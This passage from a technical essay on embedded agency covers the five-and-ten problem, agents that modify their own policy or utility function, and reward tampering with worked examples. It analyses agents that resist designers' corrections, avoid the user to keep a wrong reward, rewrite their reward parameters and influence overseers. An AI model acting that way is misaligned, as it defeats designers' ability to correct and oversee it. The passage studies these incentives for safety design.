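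Suppose the modeller tries this with the overheating agent, replacing its decision node D with a memory, a processor and an output signal. If all three have tables, nothing is left to optimise, just as when the smoker's purchase kept its table. If the modeller leaves the processor's table blank so that there is something to choose, the processor becomes the decision node and, like D, it has no inner parts.

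This difference between decision nodes and chance nodes is the strongest part of the objection, but it does not produce a wrong recommendation by itself. It can do so only if something the agent cares about depends on the process of choosing as well as on the choice.

### When thinking causes the heat

A change to the example creates such a dependence. Suppose both plans now run cool. The plan worth 8 is familiar, but the plan worth 10 is one of ten candidates, and the other nine are worthless. Only a long calculation can show which candidate is the good one, and that calculation brings the 30 per cent risk of shutdown.

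An arrow from D to H would now be false, because picking a plan does not heat anything. The calculation causes both the heat and the choice, just as the smoker's habit caused both her cough and her purchase. An intervention on D does not change the risk of overheating, so the better plan has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the familiar one 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. The better plan has the higher expected value unless shutdown is certain.

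This is good advice for an agent that has finished calculating. But an agent that picks the familiar plan from habit, without calculating, earns 8, which is more than either figure. The diagram cannot represent that option because its options are plans, and the same plan is worth only 5.6 when the agent calculates first. Cutting the arrow from habit to purchase did no harm in the smoker's case because she could no longer change her past smoking, whereas the overheating agent can still change how it chooses.

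The obvious remedy is to add an earlier decision node, Q, for whether to calculate. Q has an arrow to H, and if the agent calculates, it learns through an information link which candidate is good before it picks a plan. Without the calculation, a random candidate is worth 10/10 = 1, so the agent should take the familiar plan and earn 8. With the calculation, it can expect 7. The enlarged diagram therefore gives the right answer, which is to skip the calculation.

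Deciding Q also takes computation. If working through the enlarged diagram carries a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, the agent's real expected value is 0.99 × 8 = 7.92, and the diagram omits the loss of 0.08. The modeller could add a further decision about whether to work through the diagram, but making that decision would take computation too. In this example an engineer could sensibly stop at Q, since 7.92 is still well above 7. The error would be small, but the diagram would still not include the process that solves it.

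### Omission and structure

The two versions of the overheating case separate two complaints that the original argument combines. One is *omission*, where a particular diagram lacks something the modeller could have included, such as the risk of shutdown in the first version or the radio signals in the circuit experiment. Anyone who makes this complaint should be able to say which arrow is missing, and the modeller can fix the diagram by adding nodes or improving the tables.

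The other, structural complaint is that a choice is open in a diagram only because the diagram leaves out the process that makes the choice. Once a modeller fully specifies that process, the choice is no longer open. Adding nodes cannot fix this, because any diagram with something left to optimise still has a node whose process is unspecified.

How much the structural gap matters depends on what else the process affects. For a chess program on a well-cooled computer with plenty of time on the clock, it may not matter at all. The gap also isn't unique to causal diagrams. Soares and Fallenstein prefer a theory in which the agent asks what would follow if its algorithm, rather than its physical action, had a different output. They acknowledge that a graph for this theory would need a single node for the algorithm, and that someone would also have to identify which physical processes run it.

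### The five-and-ten problem

The five-and-ten problem shows how badly things can go if, to avoid any trouble from leaving the chooser out of the model, we put it in and let it reason about itself like any other object. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code. The world pays out whichever note the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

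The agent seems bound to take the $10, since that note really does pay more. But if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. It concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove that a proof of some statement P would make P true, then it can prove P itself. Let P be "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0". Then:

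1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent eventually finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
2. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. In formal logic, an "if ... then" statement with a false first part counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. The agent's own proof system can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove that a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove P.

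So the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. It rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and it can prove this only because it rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent cannot find the mistake by thinking further, because everything it has proved is true.

They admit to cheating slightly by making the $10 the default. A fairer agent would search for a proof of what both actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and then take the note with the better proven outcome. In the simple world, this agent takes the $10 because the genuine proof is very short. But a programmer can rewrite the world's code to do the same thing while being harder to predict. This makes the genuine proof longer but leaves the spurious one short, so the agent takes the $5 again.

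#### What a diagram does with the same problem

An influence diagram of the five-and-ten problem has two nodes, D → U, and a table that sets utility equal to the amount the agent takes. Setting D to $10 gives 10 and setting it to $5 gives 5. Even if the agent is certain to take the $5, the intervention removes that fact from the model before the options are compared. The agent that fails in the five-and-ten problem lacks a Cartesian decision node, so the problem counts in favour of having one.

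It supports the objection less directly. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the problem looks easy to people because they view it from outside. They can imagine plugging different agents into it, so they have already divided the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole, "which is most of the work". The blank node is that hole. The agent inside the problem has only two pieces of code, and nothing in them marks where to make the division. In this case the right division is easy to guess, since the world's code calls the agent only once. Guessing is harder when the world also contains copies of the agent, as in a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs.

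Spohn and Levi would stop the agent from predicting its own action at all. That would block the spurious proof, but an embedded agent would find this restriction harder to follow than a smoker would. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an ideal reasoner that follows this theory and knows its own source code therefore knows what it will do. To avoid predicting its action, it would have to either avoid learning its code or avoid drawing conclusions from it. Less perfect reasoners may fail to work out their own actions, but this isn't guaranteed.

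#### Uncertainty and experiment

Some people respond that no real machine can be sure what it will do, because its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong within that 95 per cent. They add that uncertainty makes the alternatives well defined but doesn't make the agent's beliefs about them sensible. In their example, a robot always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, in which case it might go right but would also be insane.

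Suppose going left is worth 5 and going right is worth 10, unless the robot is damaged, in which case going right causes a crash worth −100. If the robot conditions on going right, it concludes that it must be damaged and expects −100, so it always goes left, and going right remains a sign of damage. Cutting the arrow from the cosmic ray to the choice stops the robot from treating its choice as evidence of damage. If rays strike once in a million trips, going right is then worth 0.999999 × 10 − 0.000001 × 100, or just under 10. The Cartesian node again gives the better answer, provided someone has drawn the arrows correctly.

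The agent could also learn from experience if its designers forced it to try every action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict. After enough similar games, it would learn that the $10 note is worth $10. Demski and Garrabrant think that this works in many cases, but it teaches the agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably. They imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a single random theft but would not hire an agent whose policy was to steal. If so, an agent that learned from its random thefts would wrongly conclude that it could adopt a policy of stealing and still be hired.

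People have no difficulty choosing between the two notes. Someone who is sure of taking the $10 may imagine taking the $5 and think "I'd have to be blind!", but this absurd prediction is about the worse option, so it does no harm. The formal agent makes its absurd prediction about the better option, and so never takes it. Demski and Garrabrant use the case to argue that nobody has explained what an agent should believe about the options it doesn't choose, even when it knows everything else about its world. They do not expect future machines to lose money in this way.

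### A dispute about square nodes

The same disagreement came up in January 2019 in the comments on Abram Demski's blog post *CDT=EDT=UDT*. The post explores a setting in which causal, evidential and updateless decision theory might agree, a direction Demski no longer endorses. In an aside, Demski called it silly to have a special name, "influence diagram", for Bayesian networks that represent decision problems.

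A commenter defended the special node types because they show which interventions count as solutions. If a graph contains both a player's action and someone else's prediction of it, the player can tell from a square around the action which of the two to set, but not from the arrows alone. Demski replied that such labels might encourage people to think of agents as outside the world, and that the framework the post recommended was no better in this respect.

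The commenter then suggested that the special status of decisions might come from imagination. People imagine several actions before taking one, while a thermostat doesn't and can count as part of the environment. A decision node would mark a place where the modeller expects that sort of thinking. Demski disagreed, arguing that all the nodes are equally imaginary because the network is only a model of the world. The commenter accepted this but still wanted to separate the things in a model that have models of their own from the things that don't.

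Demski's point about models was meant to argue against giving decisions a special status, but it also helps to defend the diagrams. If every node is part of a model, drawing a choice as a square leaves out the neurons involved without denying that they exist, just as drawing an alarm as a circle leaves out its wires. A critic has to show that the simplification leads to a bad choice or hides an incentive, as it did in the overheating cases.

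Demski's remaining complaint was that the requirement for optimal decision rules comes from outside the network. Demski wanted a kind of graph that could express this requirement, so that a reader could recognise an agent from the structure "rather than taking agency as a new primitive". Demski's one suggestion was to allow arrows that run in a circle and treat the apparent backwards causation as a sign of agency, but Demski warned that this was a really bad idea.

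The defence that a diagram is only a model also has a limit when the agent itself uses the diagram, because the diagram is then a physical part of the world it describes. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and deliberately build something else, so any map will be wrong. Few diagrams face such deliberate opposition, but an embedded agent still has to store its diagram somewhere and use energy to solve it, and other agents may be able to read it.

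## Agents that can change their own policy or utility function

An embedded agent's decision rule is stored somewhere in the world, so the agent's own actions may be able to change it. For example, a robot could plug itself into a computer terminal and patch its code, or a Mars rover could drive into a rock and damage its computer. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, count both as self-modification because both change how the agent acts afterwards. They find that whether an intelligent agent would want to change itself depends on how it calculates the value of its future.

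### Actions that choose the next policy

In the usual model of reinforcement learning, an agent acts on its environment and receives a percept, which is everything it observes at that step. Everitt, Filan and colleagues split each action into two parts. One part affects the world, as a chess move does, and the other specifies the policy that will choose the agent's next action. That next action also has two parts, so each policy chooses its successor. An agent keeps its current policy by specifying it again. In a variant of the model, the agent specifies a utility function instead of a policy, and its next action is the best one according to that function.

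With two steps, the model looks like this as a causal graph:

```
    W1 ---------> E1 ---------> U
                  |             ^
                  v             |
    N1 --> P2 --> W2 -----------+
```

The first decision has two parts, the world action W1 and the name N1. E1 is the percept that follows, P2 is the policy in force at the second step, W2 is the second world action, and U is the total utility. In an ordinary influence diagram, W2 would be a blank square with an information link from E1. Here it has a table like any other node, giving the action each policy prescribes for each percept. The first decision is therefore a cause of the rule that determines the second.

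This graph avoids Levi's complaint about planners who treat their later choices as if they already controlled them. The agent influences W2 only through the policy it names and its effects on the world in the meantime. But W1 and N1 still have no tables, and the modeller chooses the first policy from outside by working out which one is best.

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in *Gödel Machines* (2003), is designed to rewrite any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its initial code includes the program that searches for proofs, along with axioms that describe the hardware, the utility function and the code itself. The proof must also show that making the rewrite is better than continuing to search for another, which is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal.

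Practical systems test their changes instead of proving them useful. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), coding agents rewrote their own tools and workflows, which raised their score on a benchmark of coding tasks from 20 to 50 per cent. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents could also edit the procedure that generates the edits. Both teams kept the underlying language models fixed. AI systems also help to build their successors. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in the company's research organisation were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday by August 2026, while people still set the priorities.

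### Three ways to value the future

An agent that can change itself needs to settle which utility function to use when it evaluates the future, and which policy it expects to be following by then. Everitt, Filan and colleagues define three kinds of agent that settle this differently:

- A *hedonistic* agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have at that point.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function and assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions.
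- A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts its actions from the policy it will actually have.

In symbols, let u be the current utility function and π the current policy, and let u′ and π′ be the ones that the action puts in place. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The value of an action is then the expectation of

- hedonistic: u′(this step) + γ · V(rest, if π acts)
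- ignorant: u(this step) + γ · V(rest, if π acts)
- realistic: u(this step) + γ · V(rest, if π′ acts)

V is the value of all later steps, calculated the same way. The ignorant and realistic agents use u throughout, while the hedonistic agent switches to each new utility function as it takes effect.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. At each step it receives a reward between 0 and 1, and its initial utility function is that reward. The agent then discovers that, because of a bug, typing a certain command will make its utility function always return 1.

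Some invented numbers show what each agent makes of this. Let the discount factor be 0.9, so that a steady utility of 1 per step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. The agent earns 0.6 per step when it plays well, which is worth 6. Once its utility function is a constant, all moves look equally good to it, so it plays arbitrarily and earns 0.1 per step, which is worth 1. In the model, the agent can make the change alongside a good move, so its play gets worse only from the next step. The change is worth:

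- to the hedonistic agent: 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, against 6 for leaving its utility function alone
- to the ignorant agent: 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6, the same as for leaving it alone
- to the realistic agent: 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, against 6 for leaving it alone

The designers wanted good chess, so for them the change is worth 1.5 whichever agent makes it.

#### The three theorems

Theorem 14 states that a hedonistic agent can do no better than set its utility function to a constant 1 at every step. Utility can't exceed 1 per step, so no future is worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and the constant function reaches that maximum. More accurate predictions would not help. A hedonistic agent that foresees its own bad play still values the change at 10, because its new utility function also assigns 1 to bad play.

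Theorem 15 applies to ignorant agents when neither the policies nor the utility function depend on past modifications. Under that condition, changing any policy so that at one point it selects a different successor, while taking the same world action, leaves its ignorant value unchanged. The chess agent therefore has no reason to type the command or to avoid it, and the danger is that it damages itself by accident.

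Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, then at every later step its current policy chooses an action as good as the one its original policy would have chosen, judged by its original utility function. The proof shows that an optimal policy never names a successor that would act badly after some percept. The agent gives every percept at least some probability, so naming such a successor would give its present action a lower expected value than naming a better one. The next policy therefore acts optimally too, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

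The agent may still rewrite itself harmlessly, for example to make the same choices with faster code. Designers who penalised all self-modification would lose such improvements. Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but this is also true for ignorant agents, which may just as well choose one that does. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, though only in situations that the agent actually reaches. It also protects only the utility function, so a realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program that sends its reward.

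### What a dualist diagram leaves out

Everitt, Filan and colleagues remark that agents built on a dualist view, in which actions can never affect the agent itself, are typically ignorant. An ordinary influence diagram of two chess moves has the same limitation. The first move affects the board, and an information link runs from the board to the second move, but no arrow runs from the first move to the decision rule for the second. The modeller chooses both decision rules at the start and assumes that they stay in force. In the diagram, the agent therefore expects 6 whether or not it types the command that resets the utility function.

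The arrow from N1 to P2 corrects this by completing the path N1 → P2 → W2 → U. By the path criterion, the agent can then have an instrumental control incentive on its own later policy, which in the chess example is the incentive to keep playing well. The ignorant agent's diagram lacks this path. The hedonistic agent's diagram has an additional arrow straight from N1 to U, because the function named at N1 also determines how much utility the agent counts.

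The correct arrows are not enough. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that an agent could have a world model that includes self-modification and still optimise the ignorant value function. The designers therefore have to make sure that the agent can predict the effects of changing itself and that it uses those predictions when it chooses.

The model also remains dualist about the present choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) use the same model in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* and list this dualism among their assumptions. They represent self-modification by special actions to make one aspect of embedded agency mathematically manageable. They note that nothing clearly separates the agent from its environment in a fully embedded setting, so it may not be possible to define which actions count as self-modification.

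### Policies without names

The model gives policies names because the agent's actions can't include every possible policy. A policy prescribes a response to every possible history, and the history includes the names the agent has chosen so far. Suppose there are three names, and consider only policies that go left or right depending on the last name chosen. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of these, so three names are not enough. Adding names doesn't help, because eight names would allow at least 2⁸ = 256 policies, and in general n names allow at least 2ⁿ.

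Even with infinitely many names, some policies would lack a name of their own. Georg Cantor proved that for any set, finite or infinite, there are more ways to label each member "left" or "right" than there are members. Policies that choose "left" or "right" for each name therefore outnumber the names. This holds even if the names are computer programs, which are a natural choice.

Such an agent therefore cannot have a self-model that lists every policy it could follow, but it may still be able to represent the policy it does follow. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that a modeller can always add a name for an optimal policy. They start with the best way of choosing world actions alone, then define a policy that takes those actions and always names itself. Within the assumptions of the model, the agent loses nothing by leaving out the other policies, because none of them would do better.

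Hutter's AIXI has a different problem with self-models, since it could not exist in any of the environments it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the world contains another agent that runs AIXI, the true environment is not among those AIXI considers, and theorems that assume otherwise no longer apply. A smaller agent could avoid this problem by using a rough model of the other agent, but it could no longer be claimed to consider every possibility.

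### When an agent gains by changing its goals

Steve Omohundro had argued less formally that intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. From then on, it works against everything it used to want. An agent that foresees this has a reason to protect its utility function. Omohundro allows for three exceptions:

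- An agent might value having a particular utility function stored inside it. If its utility is the length of time for which its stored function has the value zero, it should change the function to zero.
- A utility function might take up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it does not expect to use.
- An agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show the change to others, so that they leave it alone.

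None of these contradicts Theorem 16, because each breaks its assumption of *modification independence*. Under this assumption, the agent's utility and its beliefs about the world depend on modifications only through the actions that follow from them. The stored zero makes utility depend directly on the modification. Freed memory and frightened rivals are effects on the world that occur whatever the agent does next.

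Invented numbers can again illustrate the case of revenge. An agent has goods worth 10, and a rival will steal goods worth 4 unless it expects retaliation. Retaliating would use up another 2, so once robbed the agent would prefer to keep the remaining 6, and the rival knows this. If the agent visibly gives itself a desire for revenge, the rival stays away and the agent keeps all 10. If the rival can't see the change, it steals anyway, and the agent retaliates and is left with 4. The change therefore helps the agent only if other agents can see it and respond. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives a friendlier example, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes others more willing to deal with it.

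Another assumption is that modifications are *explicit*, meaning that the agent knows exactly what each one does. Suppose the chess agent finds a patch that should raise its reward to 0.65 per step but may reset its utility function instead. A patch that works is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 6.45, while one that fails is worth 1.5. The agent should install it only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 11. If the agent thinks the chance is 1 in 100, it expects about 6.40 and installs the patch, but if the true chance is 1 in 2, the patch is worth just under 4. A realistic agent can therefore ruin itself by mistake. Everitt, Filan and colleagues call it an important next step to study agents that have to learn what their modifications do.

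### Agents that make mistakes

Theorem 16 also requires the agent to find the best action every time. Tětek and colleagues relax this by studying agents whose choices may fall short of the best available value by up to a small amount, ε. For such an agent, they prove that the expected loss at step t, measured from that step onwards, can be as large as

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

Because of discounting, a loss of δ at step t reduces the value at step 1 by only γ^(t−1) · δ, so a large loss in the distant future can have little effect on the value today. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 0.29 at step 11 and about 2.4 at step 31. By step 45 it reaches 10, the most the agent could ever earn.

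Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that nearly reaches this bound. Each of its policies specifies the next in a long series. With the numbers above, the first 44 policies act perfectly and all later ones earn no utility. Discounted to the first step, the lost utility is 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the agent's permitted error of 0.1, even though someone who depends on the agent at step 45 gets nothing from it.

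If an agent can't modify itself and its policy is within ε of optimal in every situation, it never loses more than ε from any point onwards. This guarantee fails for an agent that can modify itself, because a small error in its policy can lead it to adopt a much worse one.

How worrying this is depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers care that little about later steps, they have lost only 0.097. If they introduced discounting to make the calculation easier, they may have built an agent that eventually fails completely. The bound describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every careless agent will reach it. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody can correct it.

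Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in their model. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. If instead its probabilities for the next percept are off by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. These limits are the same at step 1,000 as at step 1, because the agent keeps acting on the same slightly wrong knowledge and avoids any change that looks harmful by its own standards. But the agent still knows which policy each modification will install, so the limits do not apply to the chess agent's misjudged patch.

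Self-modification can also interfere with an agent's ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that change themselves whenever they can prove that the change immediately increases their utility on the evidence they have. One example is a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes using the sign of a polynomial, and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this seems to help. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit 20 randomly labelled points, although the labels have no pattern to learn.

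Wang and colleagues prove that the usual guarantees of learning from a limited sample still hold if and only if there is a limit on the complexity of all the predictors the agent might move to. They propose accepting a change only if it improves performance on separate data by a set margin and keeps complexity below a cap. Their agents are more short-sighted than realistic agents, which would also consider their later performance, so the result does not contradict Theorem 16, but it does show that the value of a proof of improvement depends on how improvement is measured.

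### Resistance to correction

A realistic agent refuses its designers' corrections for the same reason it refuses the constant utility function. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a chess robot whose owners want it to play checkers as well. The robot would resist because it would play less chess. Suppose the new goal would halve the chess agent's reward to 0.3 per step, starting from the next step. By its current utility function, accepting the change is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.3, compared with 6 for staying as it is. The agent would therefore sacrifice up to 2.7 to prevent the correction. It gives no weight to whether its designers made a mistake the first time, unless its current utility function already does.

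Omohundro suggests that a system might still accept new goals if it would otherwise be shut down. If the chess agent expects to earn nothing after this step unless it accepts, refusing is worth only 0.6, while accepting is worth 3.3. This gives it a reason to accept only while the threat is credible.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and mention two related ones. Some designers want an agent's utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, but a realistic agent may prefer to modify itself to stop learning. Designers may also make an agent occasionally try actions that seem worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. These experiments usually lower the agent's expected utility, so it may remove the part of itself that makes them.

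*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes an agent that plans as if goal updates sent through a designated channel would leave its goals unchanged. The chess agent would then expect a value of 6 whether or not its designers' update arrived, so it would have no reason to block the update. This deliberately repeats the ignorant agent's mistake, but only for updates sent through that channel. The agent would remain realistic about the command that sets its utility function to 1, so it would still have a reason not to type it.

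## Agents that can change their reward process

The chess agent could reset a utility function stored inside it. Most reinforcement learning agents get their rewards from a separate program, which takes information about the world and returns a number. That program runs on a physical computer, so an embedded agent may be able to change it. Some versions of *Super Mario* have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain sequences of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. In a 1954 experiment, rats that could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centre became so addicted that they forgot to eat and sleep.

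Everitt and colleagues analyse the problem in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in 2019. They call the program the implemented reward function. The observed reward is the number it sends to the agent, and the intended reward is the number that matches what the designers want. Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the observed reward. Exploiting a badly written reward function without interfering with that process is not tampering, and their designs do not address it.

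### Two routes to a reward

In the three-step process drawn earlier, each reward depended on the state through a table that never changed. Everitt and colleagues turn the table into a variable. Write F1, F2 and F3 for the implemented reward function at each step, and F* for the intended one. The observed reward at step t is R(S_t; F_t), while the intended reward is R(S_t; F*). Each F is a chance node with a table of its own, P(F_{t+1} | F_t, F*, S_t, A_t), because the function can change when the user corrects it or when the agent does something to it. The first action now has two routes to the next reward:

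```
          +-----> F2 -----+
          |               v
    A1 ---+               R2
          |               ^
          +-----> S2 -----+
```

The designers want the agent to use the lower route, by improving the state of the world. The upper route, A1 → F2 → R2, also satisfies the path criterion, so the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on its own reward function. This is Claim 1, that a standard agent, which maximises observed reward, may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. It has no such goal if, for example, the function already gives every state the maximum reward.

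Some influence on F2 is legitimate, such as asking the user for a correction. Designers usually assume that the implemented function will come to match the intended one if certain conditions hold, such as nobody editing the implemented function's source code or corrupting the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. The arrows alone therefore aren't enough to identify tampering. Someone also has to specify the conditions and which part of the world counts as the reward function.

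### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues test each design on a version of their grid of rocks and diamonds in which the reward function has a physical location:

```
    .     Agent   Wall      Goal   Goal
    .     User    .         .      .
    .     .       Diamond   Rock   .
    r     .       .         .      Rock
    d     .       .         .      .
```

The observed reward at each step is d times the number of diamonds in the goal area plus r times the number of rocks there. Stepping on the tile marked d or r flips that parameter between −1 and +1. Stepping on the user's tile sets d to +1 and r to −1, the values the user wants. At the start, d is −1 and r is +1, so the agent is rewarded for rocks and penalized for diamonds. The designers assume that the agent will not bypass the user's tile or step on the parameter tiles.

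A standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds. Suppose it can deliver only one of each. It then observes a reward of 2 per step, although the intended reward is 1 − 1 = 0. Without tampering, it could observe at most 1 per step. If n steps of reward remain and tampering uses up k of them, the agent gets 2(n − k) instead of n, so it gains by tampering whenever k is less than half of n.

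### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Schmidhuber faced this problem with the Gödel machine, which can rewrite its own reward function. He solved it by having the agent evaluate every simulated future with its current reward function. At step k the agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; F_k) over future steps, whereas a standard agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; F_t). The agent can't tamper with F_k because it is already in place when the agent acts. Everitt and colleagues call this design current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function.

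Such an agent may pursue a different objective at each step. It could push rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. This behaviour is time-inconsistent because the agent later abandons a plan that was optimal by its earlier objective. What the agent does about its reward function depends on whether it takes these changes of objective into account when it plans.

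#### An agent that foresees the change

Everitt and colleagues call an agent that foresees its own time-inconsistency "TI-considering". Its diagram has a separate decision-maker for each time step. The one that chooses A1 scores all states with F1, and the one that chooses A2 scores them with F2. No arrow now runs from F2 to the first decision-maker's rewards, so the direct route has gone. A longer one remains:

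A1 → F2 → A2 → S3 → R3, as scored by F1

The first decision-maker can therefore have a reason to influence the reward function in order to steer its successor. Three assumptions, each of which removes some arrows, determine what it will want to do:

- The function is *private*, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It is *uninformative*, so knowing it does not help anyone predict how the world will change.
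- Rewards are *state-based*, so the score for a state does not depend on which function is installed at the time.

Under these assumptions, the only instrumental goal the agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it (Claim 2). The function matters to the first decision-maker only through its effect on A2, and a successor that still follows F1 will choose what is best under F1. A change counts as preserving the function if every policy that is optimal under the new function was also optimal under the old one. Together, the three assumptions are the modification independence of Theorem 16, and the agent is a version of the realistic agent.

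On the grid, the agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. To push the nearer rock up into the goal area, the agent must stand below it, which takes five moves across the user's tile or seven around it. The agent takes the longer route because a correction would make its later selves gather diamonds, which F1 penalises. Once one rock is in the goal area, the agent observes a reward of 1 per step, while the intended reward is −1.

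#### An agent that ignores the change

A "TI-ignoring" agent chooses A1 as if it would also choose A2 by the standards of F1, without seeing F2. Its diagram therefore has a single decision-maker, and no path leads from F2 to any of its rewards. By Claim 3, this agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function at all, as long as the function is private and state-based. The function doesn't have to be uninformative, because the agent assumes that it will never observe later versions.

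On the grid, this agent sets off to collect rocks and takes the shorter route, which crosses the user's tile. The user corrects the parameters, and from then on the agent gathers diamonds, for an intended reward of 1 per step. But if the user had stood in a far corner, the agent would have had no reason to go there and would have kept gathering rocks.

Designers choosing between the two agents must decide whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than being able to change it. The assumptions can also fail in practice. The reward function is no longer private if other agents can read it, as in the earlier case of revenge. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful about the world, a TI-considering agent may make the change to see the reaction.

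The diagram has no arrow from F2 to A2 because it represents how the agent plans. In the real world, F2 does influence A2, since otherwise there would be no point in correcting the function. Claim 3 applies only to an agent that really plans as the diagram shows. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this hypothetical objective may restrict how designers can train the agent, though they suggest that Q-learning, a common algorithm, may naturally ignore changes to the function.

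### Learning the intended reward

An agent that ignores future corrections can't prepare for them. It might, for example, break something that the corrected reward function would have rewarded it for protecting. Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that expect to learn more about their objective but cannot change what there is to learn.

A direct learning agent tries to maximise the intended reward. Its diagram has arrows from F* to the rewards, and chance nodes for data from the user (D1, D2 and so on) replace the nodes for the implemented function. F* influences these data. No action can affect F*, so the agent cannot tamper with its objective. It might still want to manipulate the data, but any path from the data to a reward passes through one of the agent's later actions, as in D2 → A2 → S3 → R3, so the only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative. Claim 4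 states this result, on the assumptions that the data are private, that F* does not directly influence the states and that the rewards do not depend on the data.

Suppose the agent on the grid thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks. Delivering a diamond then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If the agent believes that users report their wishes correctly 95 per cent of the time, a request for diamonds raises the expected value to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The agent therefore goes to the user as soon as it can.

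The result depends heavily on the 95 per cent figure. The agent never observes F*, so it cannot learn from experience how well the data reflect it, and the designers have to supply the number. If they had mistakenly entered 50 per cent, the agent would learn nothing from the user's answer and would ignore it. A direct learning agent can also seek information too aggressively. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user, and Claim 4 does not rule out this behaviour.

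#### The reward function that would have resulted

A counterfactual RF agent avoids having to specify how the data relate to F*. It maximises the reward function that the user would have produced if the agent had followed some fixed and harmless policy. To represent this, Everitt and colleagues use a twin network, a graph with two copies of most variables. One copy represents what actually happens, and the other represents what would have happened under the safe policy. Simplified, and with a prime for each variable in the second copy, it looks like this:

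```
    actual:        A1 ---> S2 ---> A2 ---> S3 ---> R3

^
    safe policy:   A1' --> F2' --> F3' ------------+
```

The reward is the hypothetical function F3′ applied to the actual state S3. The actions in the lower row have fixed probability tables, so the agent has no choices there, and no path leads from A1 to F3′. The actual reward function, which the simplified drawing omits, still provides evidence about the hypothetical one. According to Claim 5, if the actual function is private, uninformative and state-based, the agent's only instrumental goal for it is to make it better evidence of the hypothetical function.

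On the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. Once the agent has explored enough to know how the user makes corrections, it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. The designers don't need to specify how honest or careful the user is, but the agent does have to learn causal mechanisms that work the same way in both copies. If the user sees the agent damage the floor and corrects the reward function, the agent may ignore the correction because the safe policy would not have damaged the floor.

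*MONA* (2025) removes paths by shortening the agent's horizon. An ordinary agent can have a control incentive on every state and reward that follows its action. An agent trained with MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) has one only on the next state, the reward for that state and an overseer's approval of it. Such an agent has no incentive to tamper now for the sake of a later reward. But the overseer's approval is still on a path from the action, so the agent can have an incentive to influence the overseer.

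### Deceiving the reward function

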